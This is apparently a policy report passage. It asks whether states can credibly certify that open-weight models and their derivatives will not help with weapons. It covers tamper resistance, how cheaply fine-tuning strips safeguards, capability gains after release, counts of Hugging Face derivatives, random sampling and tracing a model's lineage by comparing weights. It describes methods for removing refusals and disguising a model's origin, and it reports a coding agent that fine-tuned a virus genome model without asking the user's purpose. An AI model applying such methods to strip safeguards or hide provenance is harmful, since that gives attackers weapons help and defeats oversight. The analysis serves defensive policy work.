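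A newer method uses other means to make removed knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data, then repeatedly adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of them. For a model with 1.03 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring it level with an unfiltered one, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone was twentyfold, up from threefold in their smallest model, and general ability suffered little.

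In absolute terms the barrier is still tiny. Using the estimate of six operations per weight per token, the attack takes

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP,

which a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could complete in about half a minute. After filtering alone it would take less than two seconds. A method that multiplies the attacker's cost by 20 would be valuable for a model that already cost $100,000 to restore. Glarou and Jaggi have shown the multiplication only for models that cost almost nothing.

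### Why a number of steps says little

Researchers usually report tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard withstands, but the size of a step varies between studies. A step covered about 33,000 tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and about 262,000 in the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, so 10,000 steps in the latter process about as many tokens as 80,000 in the former. Tokens are a better unit, but each one takes more computation to process in a larger model. Counting computing operations accounts for this difference but leaves out the price of chips, the data and the attacker's time. Casper and colleagues cite the lack of an agreed measure as one reason results in this field are hard to compare or trust.

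An attacker who can run 100 training steps can also run 10,000 by changing one number and waiting. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that the amount their models withstood is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Casper made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training run, which is about 1/600 of the EU's one-third threshold for treating a modifier as a provider.

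The choice of attack can matter more than how long it runs. A safeguard may fail quickly at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and survive much longer at another. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched many settings, and Glarou and Jaggi reported the attack they found that required the fewest resources. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) recommends measuring a model throughout fine-tuning, because testing only before and after can miss a dangerous stage in between.

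People can also change a model in ways besides fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues mention merging, compression, distillation and the removal of selected weights, and say that researchers have not yet properly tested tamper-resistant models against these methods. Merging is a concern for derivatives because somebody could combine a filtered model with a related unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether developers can build in enough resistance to make misuse meaningfully harder.

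### What a certificate could say

An attack that removes a safeguard for $80 shows that removal costs at most $80, but a failed $1 million attack does not establish a minimum cost. An accurate certificate of tamper resistance would therefore have to state a cost, a set of attacks and a date. It might read: "Between 1 and 30 November 2026, two independent teams used the nine attacks listed here, with up to $100,000 of computing and $50,000 of data for each. None of the resulting models scored above 40 percent on the named tests, with or without relevant documents to consult." These figures are invented, and no published experiment comes near them, but a government could truthfully sign a statement of this kind.

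An estimate of an attack's cost needs a date because each part of the cost can fall. Chips become cheaper, AI agents reduce the skill an attacker needs, and the cost of data can fall suddenly. Suppose an attack requires $50,000 of carefully prepared text and $50 of computing. The first attacker pays $50,050, but if they share the text, the next attacker pays only $50. If the first attacker uploads the altered weights, nobody else has to pay anything.

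The last case is the most serious for a state that wants to vouch for derivatives, because one person who removes a model's safeguard and publishes the result can remove it for everyone. The certified cost of removing the safeguard would therefore have to exceed the budget of the richest party willing to publish the modified model, not just that of a typical terrorist. That party could be an honest company, like the biology start-up in METR's example.

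Other states would also have trouble checking the certificate. To repeat the test exactly, they would need the attackers' data and code, which show how to undo the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, the removed data and the fine-tuning code for this reason, and Black and colleagues left some of their methods out of the published paper. Other states can still devise their own attacks on the published weights. If those attacks fail, these states must either accept the original testers' account of what they tried or send trusted experts to examine the work in confidence.

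## How a released model can become more useful after its test

A certificate would need a date even if nobody ever altered the weights, because people find better ways to use a model and the software and hardware around it improve. Other developers also publish stronger models, which an attacker may prefer. A thorough test can anticipate some of the improvements in how a model is used, but it doesn't limit what other developers publish.

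### The same weights a year later

Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected early evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed techniques for improving a trained model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and programs that guide the model through a long task. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although they typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training run.

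Legal thresholds don't account for such gains. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. If somebody then writes software that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the model performs on some tasks like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its legal status doesn't change. The gains in the survey applied to particular tests, so they can't simply be multiplied together. Developers have since trained many of these habits into their models, so a clever prompt probably adds less now than in 2023.

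Search and tools still matter because they supply what a model lacks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, answered biology questions well when given the relevant papers. In cybersecurity, new material appears every week. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Next year's fixes will reveal new flaws for the same model to exploit, and a test run today can't include them.

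A user can also let a model work for longer. The Decoder reports an experiment by Lyptus Research with GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model. The researchers measured its time horizon, which is roughly how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks it can complete. With a budget of two million tokens per task, the horizon was 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it was 10.5 hours. Lyptus also found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so five times as many tokens brought as much improvement as

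5.7 × log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress in the models themselves. This is one result for one closed model, but it shows how much a test can miss if the testers stop too soon.

Repeated attempts can also make a model more useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt therefore has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can easily recognise a success, such as gaining access to a computer system. They help less in biology, because a novice with a hundred different laboratory protocols can't tell which one works without trying them.

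The price of an attempt can also fall. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cost of simulated network attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which generally did not get as far. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge. That many runs would cost about $440 at the DeepSeek price.

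### Coding agents and the skill an attacker needs

Fine-tuning data and specialised models can add abilities that the original model lacked. Until recently, somebody had to know how to use them, but coding agents (language models that write and run programs over many steps) now do much of the work of using them.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, describes three ways coding agents affect biological AI models. Agents can operate these models for people who don't know how, and they let experts try many more designs. They can help remove safeguards by fine-tuning a model on data its developers left out. They may also speed up the building of new biological models, some of which need only small teams. Three graduate students took four months to build one that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold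 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting molecular structures.

Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, tested the second effect in March 2026. Over one weekend and for about $760, she used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to repeat Black and colleagues' fine-tuning of the genome model Evo 2 on human viruses. The agent found that the earlier researchers had withheld their data, and at her request it assembled a similar set from public sources. It then ran the fine-tuning, and never refused or asked about her purpose.

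The improvement was modest. Righetti and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. The median fell from 3.61 to 2.44 for the viruses in the training data. For a small set that the model had not seen, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, and that change could be due to chance. They consider the altered model a low risk because better ones are already public. Lukosiute had training code that another group had published after the original attack, so the weekend can't be compared directly with the several weeks Black had needed. An AI engineer is also not a novice at fine-tuning. A proper comparison would need a second group doing the same work without an agent.

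Even so, her experience undermines any test that assumes a fixed level of skill. The attack became easier because another company, Anthropic, had improved Claude, while Evo 2's weights stayed the same. Anthropic could still train Claude to refuse such work or monitor for it, but an attacker can avoid both obstacles once an open-weight model can do the same job.

Data may remain the tighter limit. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware, but it learned from a database of protein structures that had taken decades and about $12 billion to build. An agent can't replace experiments that nobody has done, but it can gather results scattered across the appendices of published papers. A newly released dataset could also suddenly remove the limit for a particular danger. Righetti and colleagues therefore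 recommend controlling access to the most dangerous datasets and screening orders for synthetic DNA, measures that would still work when coding is easy.

### What trials with people have measured

All these gains are in what a model or agent can do. Uplift also depends on the user, and a few groups have measured it directly by giving some participants AI and others only the internet.

In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of a virus laboratory. Those with AI did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task as those without it, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made them somewhat worse or more than twice as good. Almost no one in either group completed the whole series. A trial by Romero-Severson and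 colleagues (2025), with ten participants, was also inconclusive.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but scored lower than the AI models did alone. The novices evidently failed to use some of the models' ability. Software that requires less of the user could recover part of it without any change to the weights.

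Experts may gain more from AI help than beginners do. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 on planning tasks related to biological threats, it used a version that would not refuse. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten among 50 experts and by 0.25 among 50 students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Two years later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a clearer effect. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable. There seem to be no trials of what experts gain in the laboratory.

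A state could truthfully report that a given trial found no significant difference, but it should not restate this as "the model gives no uplift". Hong's participants used models from mid-2025. By April 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.6. On Epoch AI's general index of model ability, it scores higher than o3 and slightly higher than GPT-5, which were OpenAI's leading models in the summer of 2025. A derivative may differ further because it no longer refuses requests, was trained on specialist data or runs inside better software. RAND's 2024 study of attack planning found little benefit from AI, but it used models that sometimes refused, so its result is weak evidence about a version that always complies.

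The comparison group changes as well. If *P* is a person's chance of success, uplift is

*U* = *P*(with the model) − *P*(with other available means).

Suppose a novice has a 7 percent chance of succeeding with a model and a 5 percent chance without it. A year later, better software raises the chance with the model to 20 percent, while other free models raise the chance without it to 18 percent. The uplift is still two percentage points, but the novice is almost three times as likely to succeed. Reporting only the difference would hide this increase, so a useful report needs both chances, along with the model version, the tools, the users' experience and the date.

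### How far open models trail closed ones

An attacker doesn't have to improve an old model if a better one is available. Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first, and open-weight models follow after a lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at three months, and in May 2026 it reported four months for the year so far. A November 2025 update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put the lag at less than one year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published when Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, reported that policymakers in Washington had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

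The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. To account for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model wins in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When it requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the estimated lag rises from four months to six.

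The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a different general index on December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because time had passed. If every new open leader arrived 64 days behind and led for 60 days, the lag would rise from 64 to 124 days before each replacement and average 94. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

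General scores can hide differences between subjects. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity. A separate AISI analysis in July estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month estimate from long simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and persist. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 in October.

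The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore four to five months behind in cybersecurity, measured to the publication of its weights, but only about two months behind on the general index.

Each method has known errors, and not all of them bias the results in the same direction. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so the comparison may leave out the most capable one. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

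All the estimates are also retrospective, because researchers can measure how long an open model took to reach a level only after it has done so. In July, AISI declined to predict when open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By September, Anthropic's researchers had judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, and "strong" may not mean equal to the April models, but the time from April to September is only a month or two shorter than Barry's estimate.

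These cyber figures don't apply to biology. As a rough comparison, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss came close to o3 on several biology exams in OpenAI's tests, less than four months after o3's release. This is weak evidence of a general lag because it comes from one company's model after expensive training by the company's own staff.

### How much time a pledge on closed models would buy

If states promised only that closed models would not help with weapons, the lag between closed and open-weight models would determine how long a new ability stayed out of public hands. In the example below, a closed model first reaches a dangerous level on January 1, 2027, and its developer keeps effective safeguards on it. Somebody removes the refusals from the first equally capable open model within a week of its release, and defenders need eight months to prepare.

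| Event | 3-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model reaches the level | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Open-weight model matches it | April 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Refusal-removed copy is available | April 8, 2027 | January 8, 2028 |
| Defenders finish preparing | September 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 |
| Result | almost 5 months unprotected | about 4 months to spare |

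With a three-month lag, defenders would still be too late even if the pledge were kept perfectly, though three months of preparation would be better than none. Anthropic used a similar interval in 2026 by giving Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the repair and users have to install it. Preparing for a biological threat could take much longer if it involves developing and producing a vaccine.

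The first open model at a given level of capability may need a rack of data-centre chips, which limits who can run it privately, but that limit is also temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models from a year or less before. To lengthen that delay, a state would have to hold back open releases at that level or slow whatever lets open models catch up, which may include distillation. Supervising its closed developers more strictly would not be enough on its own.

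### What a release-time test can include

Testers can include most improvements that exist on the day of the test. They can give the model search, relevant papers and the best available agent software, connect it to existing biological models, and fine-tune it on data that an attacker could obtain. They can also run a trial in which both novices and experts use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. These steps cost more than a set of exam questions.

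The effect of using more computing to run a model is partly predictable. Testers can run the model with budgets of two, ten and fifty million tokens and report how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they should say so rather than present the last score as the maximum. Falling prices then do less to make the result outdated, because other states can use the curve to estimate what a richer attacker, or an ordinary one a year later, might achieve. The curve may still not predict the effect of a sudden improvement in the software.

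The test can't include agent software, datasets or specialised models that don't exist yet, or a future coding agent that lets a beginner do an engineer's work. Developers could leave a safety margin by publishing only models that score well below the dangerous level. But the Lyptus experiment found that a larger token budget alone produced a gain worth ten months of progress, so a margin that allows only for small improvements could be far too narrow.

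States could repeat the test on published models every six months, or whenever much better agent software appears. A bad result would at least warn defenders and show how large a safety margin the next release needs. Retests would cover only the models on the list, however. If a more capable open model comes out in another country, a state's declaration about its own firms' models can remain accurate while the danger to its citizens increases.

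## Counts of derivatives on model hubs

Officials would need a list of derivatives to retest them as well as the original releases. The closest thing to such a list is Hugging Face's public catalogue, which shows each model's download count and, if the uploader supplied it, the name of the model it came from. Several groups have used the catalogue to count models, usually to see which developers are ahead. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for instance, combines download and derivative counts to compare Chinese and American models. These counts don't measure whether a model would help with a weapon.

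### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the catalogue entries of 1.86 million models. An entry can include a tag that identifies a parent model and how the uploader changed it, whether by fine-tuning, compression, merging or adding an adapter. The researchers traced each model back through its declared parents to a model that declared none.

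The family tree for one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models has 147 members. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 13 as compressed copies and 5 as fine-tunes. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tunes. If IBM had to check only the direct derivatives, it would miss seven-eighths of the family.

Most families have fewer generations than this. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each model in this part of the data has at most one parent, so about 21 percent of the fine-tuned models (40,922 ÷ 191,072) were made from another fine-tune, and about 6 percent were at least three steps from the original. The longest lines of descent, which include other kinds of derivative, span nearly 40 generations.

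These figures cover only the relationships that uploaders declared. If an uploader leaves the tag blank, the model has no visible parent, though other researchers try to infer the missing link from the weights. The trees also separate some models that most people would group together. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in several sizes, and each size starts its own tree because none is a fine-tune of another.

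Licence restrictions can be lost when people publish derivatives. About 15 percent of the parent–child pairs with a recorded licence had different licences, and most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which restricts certain uses. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence from its parent, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that some of these changes breach the original terms. A government could truthfully declare that its firms' licences prohibit weapons work, but many people who download a derivative would never see the prohibition.

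Model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model's training, uses and risks, also tend to be shorter for derivatives. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and around 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An inspector trying to learn how and why someone had changed a model would often find only text that the training software had filled in.

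Laufer and colleagues also found that the tags and descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either model's resembled the parent's. The comparison didn't cover how the models behave, so a state can't use it to argue that a derivative would pass a test because its sibling did.

### Whose model people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Raw counts are misleading because software often fetches the same file repeatedly, so the paper counts one download per user per day. For many comparisons it also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because much of that traffic is automated.

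Longpre and colleagues had to decide whether to credit downloads of a derivative to the person who made it or to the developer of the original model. They consider both methods valid and use each for different purposes. Negotiators face a similar choice about where to assign responsibility, and the results differ considerably depending on which option they choose.

When the researchers credited downloads to whoever uploaded the file, lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form, had the largest share of any account for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. It had 16.4 percent of downloads, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek and 4.6 percent for Qwen's own account. Individuals with no stated affiliation and online groups with no home country together had 57.6 percent. A treaty that assigned each model to its uploader's state would therefore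 have no obvious state for more than half of these downloads.

Longpre and colleagues describe these accounts as a new layer between the original developers and the users. Compressed models' share of downloads grew fivefold over the period, while the share of models using adapters and similar methods grew by 40 percent. Compression is usually harmless, but it means users often run a different file from the one the developer tested. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of Qwen in GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers.

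National labels are no clearer for large models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that most of the American open-weight models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in that time, many of them adapted to run well on their own chips. If the United States promised to test every release by an American firm, it would have to say whether the promise covered a Chinese model converted by AMD.

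### Why the totals for Qwen differ

Qwen has more known derivatives than any other model family. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 of them, 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. Qwen's total had grown since January by roughly 180 to 210 repositories (each the page and files for one model) a day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) by email that same month that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives.

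Part of the gap may come from the two companies counting different platforms. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Hugging Face counts only activity on its own hub, while Alibaba also runs ModelScope, a large Chinese hub. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that Alibaba's download total for Qwen covers several platforms. Alibaba's derivative total may also cover them.

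The definition of a derivative probably matters more. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included, which is about 1.8 times as many. If that ratio still held in August, the broader count would have been about 268,000, which would close most of the gap to Alibaba's figure without any models from other hubs.

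| Count | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026 | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, March 2026, every model tagged "Qwen" | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, November 2026 | over 170,000 |

The last figure comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). It fits the August count and growth rate, which together imply between 173,000 and 177,000 by the end of November.

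Most of these models are adapters, which are small additions to Qwen. A table on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, divides an earlier total of 134,553 into 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes, 9,564 compressed copies and 1,761 others. It lists no merges for Qwen or the other 19 organisations, though many merges exist, so they must be either missing or counted in another column. The table also lists 38,823 derivatives, nearly all of them adapters, for Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. These add to the hub's totals but have little to do with guiding someone through growing a pathogen.

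If a state declared that its firms' models have 151,448 derivatives, a rival could report twice as many and both figures could be accurate. Others could check the declaration only if it named the hub, the date and the tags counted.

### Popular models and obscure ones

Officials don't have to treat all these files alike, because very few are downloaded often. By August 2026, the hub had 2.96 million public models. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5 percent of repositories received 99.2 percent of downloads, and 85.6 percent of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

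The busiest 1.5 percent is about 44,400 repositories. If an automatic test took ten chip-hours per model at $2 per chip-hour, testing all of them once would cost about $890,000. Large models would cost more to test, but many of the others could be skipped because they only sort pictures or transcribe speech. Either a government or Hugging Face could afford this.

Statistics on the concentration of downloads need as much care as counts of derivatives. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, but the percentages from August 2026 imply only about 426,000. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of models, the two reports must have used different measures of downloads. Hugging Face wrote in March that the 200 most downloaded models received 49.6 percent of downloads. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues,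 that share went to the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Hugging Face seems to have misread the paper, and a monitoring programme based on the March figure would cover far too few models.

Popularity is also a poor guide to danger. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. The AI Wire notes that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. One of those 25, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It converts sentences into numbers so that a search engine can compare them, and it can't write text. Inspectors would do better to start with derivatives of the most capable models and use downloads to decide which of those to test first.

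Downloads are concentrated in a few models, which makes it practical to test what most users run, but these tests would miss models that few people download. A model with 40 downloads hardly affects the statistics, but if it gives competent help with nerve agents, up to 40 people have it. Any of them can upload it again under another name, and its count then starts from zero. A weapons-assistance commitment is mainly about a handful of unusual users, who may look for an obscure file.

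### Testing a random sample

Inspectors could cover the obscure models by drawing some at random. Suppose they have a complete list of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, choose 1,000 by lottery and test each for help with weapons, and all 1,000 pass. If *p* is the proportion of all the derivatives that would fail, the chance of drawing 1,000 that pass is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This chance is 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. The inspectors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 0.3 percent of the derivatives would fail. But 0.3 percent of 151,448 is about 450 models, and an attacker may need only one.

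Larger samples reduce the number slowly. The table assumes that every model in the sample passes.

| Models tested | Failing models that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 450 |
| 10,000 | about 44 |
| 39,000 | about 10 |
| 144,000 | none |

To rule out even one dangerous derivative at this level of confidence, inspectors would have to test 95 percent of the list. The list would be out of date by the time they finished, because at the growth rate in Hugging Face's August report, people add another 1,000 Qwen derivatives about every five days. Some of the uploading now takes little human effort. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds on the hub.

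The calculation also assumes that the test never passes a dangerous model. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the limit after 1,000 passes rises from about 450 to about 570. About 700 models in the sample would probably be adapters, judging by the proportions in *hf derivatives monthly*, and the inspectors would have to combine each one with the right original before testing it.

Inspectors who mainly want to find dangerous models could look for large, recent derivatives whose descriptions advertise missing refusals or training on biology, rather than rely on a random sample. This targeted search would probably find more failures per hundred tests. But if it found none, the inspectors could not use that result to estimate the failure rate for the whole list, because they had not chosen the models at random. A state might reasonably pay for both a targeted search and a random sample.

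The lottery excludes unpublished derivatives and public ones whose uploaders did not name the parent model. The 0.3 percent applies only to the list from which the inspectors drew, and nobody knows how many private derivatives exist. Private derivatives may also be more likely than public ones to help with weapons, since a person who has trained a model to do so has an obvious reason not to upload it.

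### Claims that a count can support

A state's rivals can use hub records to check whether it tested and authorised every release, but only if the states agree on whether a firm's compressed copies and its versions of foreign models count as releases.

A state could also make a narrower declaration about derivatives. For example, it could say that on August 14, 2026 it obtained a list of all models on Hugging Face that named a Qwen model as their parent, drew 1,000 at random, and found that every one scored below an agreed level on named tests. If it published the list and its sampling method, other states could repeat the tests on the same files or draw their own sample. It could add that, among derivatives of its firms' most capable models, it had tested every one with more than, say, 500 downloads, counted by a stated rule.

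Even 151,448 harmless derivatives would be weak evidence that nobody can turn a released model into one that helps with weapons, because most of the people who made them were trying to do something else. A download log also cannot establish that nobody received help, since it records at most which accounts fetched a file.

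## Tracing a derivative to its original model

If a duty covers derivatives, investigators need a way to show that a model comes from a particular original, even when its uploader didn't name that original. They can compare the two models' weights or answers, or look for a hidden mark that the original's developer planted before release.

### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to name a parent model and doesn't check the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study in which more than 60 percent of the site's models documented no parent.

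Companies sometimes do not disclose a parent model even when they are entitled to use it. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said the use was authorised. Cursor said the original model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much computing as Kimi's, or about nine times the EU's threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider.

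People can also name a false parent for a model, perhaps to benefit from the reputation of one that has passed a safety test. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a way to check such claims. On models from the Llama 3 family, the check would score a true claim higher than a false one 97.7 percent of the time.

A shared design is weak evidence of ancestry, because anyone can train a new model to a published design. In its description of RakutenAI-3.0, the Japanese company Rakuten credits "the open-source community" but doesn't name a parent model. The page for a compressed copy, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, lists its design as DeepSeek-V3's. Only comparing the weights of the two models could show whether Rakuten started from DeepSeek's.

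### Comparing the weights

The simplest comparison uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Two identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so it can identify only exact copies.

Statistical comparison can identify altered copies too, because fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. Two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs match. If *a* and *b* are lists of weights from the same positions in two models, their cosine similarity is

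cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines this measure with three others. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. A 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

In a test on 13 derivatives whose developers had documented the parent model, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It produced no false matches among 107 wrong pairings, but with so few pairings, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 percent.

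Heavy retraining weakens the signal. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Llama 2 with three known descendants. Two scored above 0.99, but Code Llama, which had extensive further training, scored 0.336. Code Llama was still easy to distinguish from seven separately trained models of the same design, which scored 0.0004 or less.

Somebody can also disguise a model by renumbering its internal units. Part of each layer multiplies its input by a table *W*₁, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second table *W*₂. Shuffling the rows of *W*₁ and the columns of *W*₂ in the same way leaves the model's answers unchanged but puts most of the weights in new positions. In four public model families, the shuffle removed more than 93 percent of the ordinary cosine signal. Thakur and Khoury compare the product *W*₂*W*₁ instead, which the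 shuffle doesn't affect. They also attacked their own method on small test networks. Bringing the score down to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5 percent, and pushing it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12 percent. They don't know whether the attack would work on a large language model.

Changes that developers make openly can hide a model's origin, just as deliberate disguise can. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had openly expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

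Merging leaves a more informative trace, because the merged weights are roughly a weighted average of the parents':

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + α₃*x*₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

An investigator who has all the parents of a merged model can calculate each parent's share. For Monarch-7B, Bin Adil and Aamir calculated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the investigator has to guess the parents first. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list of candidates, the calculation gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

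Compression usually leaves the parent recognisable, but at 4 bits or fewer per weight, the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from a light fine-tune. The tool then can't tell a compressed copy from a fine-tuned one. This is a serious gap in verifying commitments against weapons assistance, because the compressed copy might still refuse dangerous requests and the fine-tuned one might not.

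Weight comparison cannot detect distillation if the student starts from fresh weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models did.

### Which model came first

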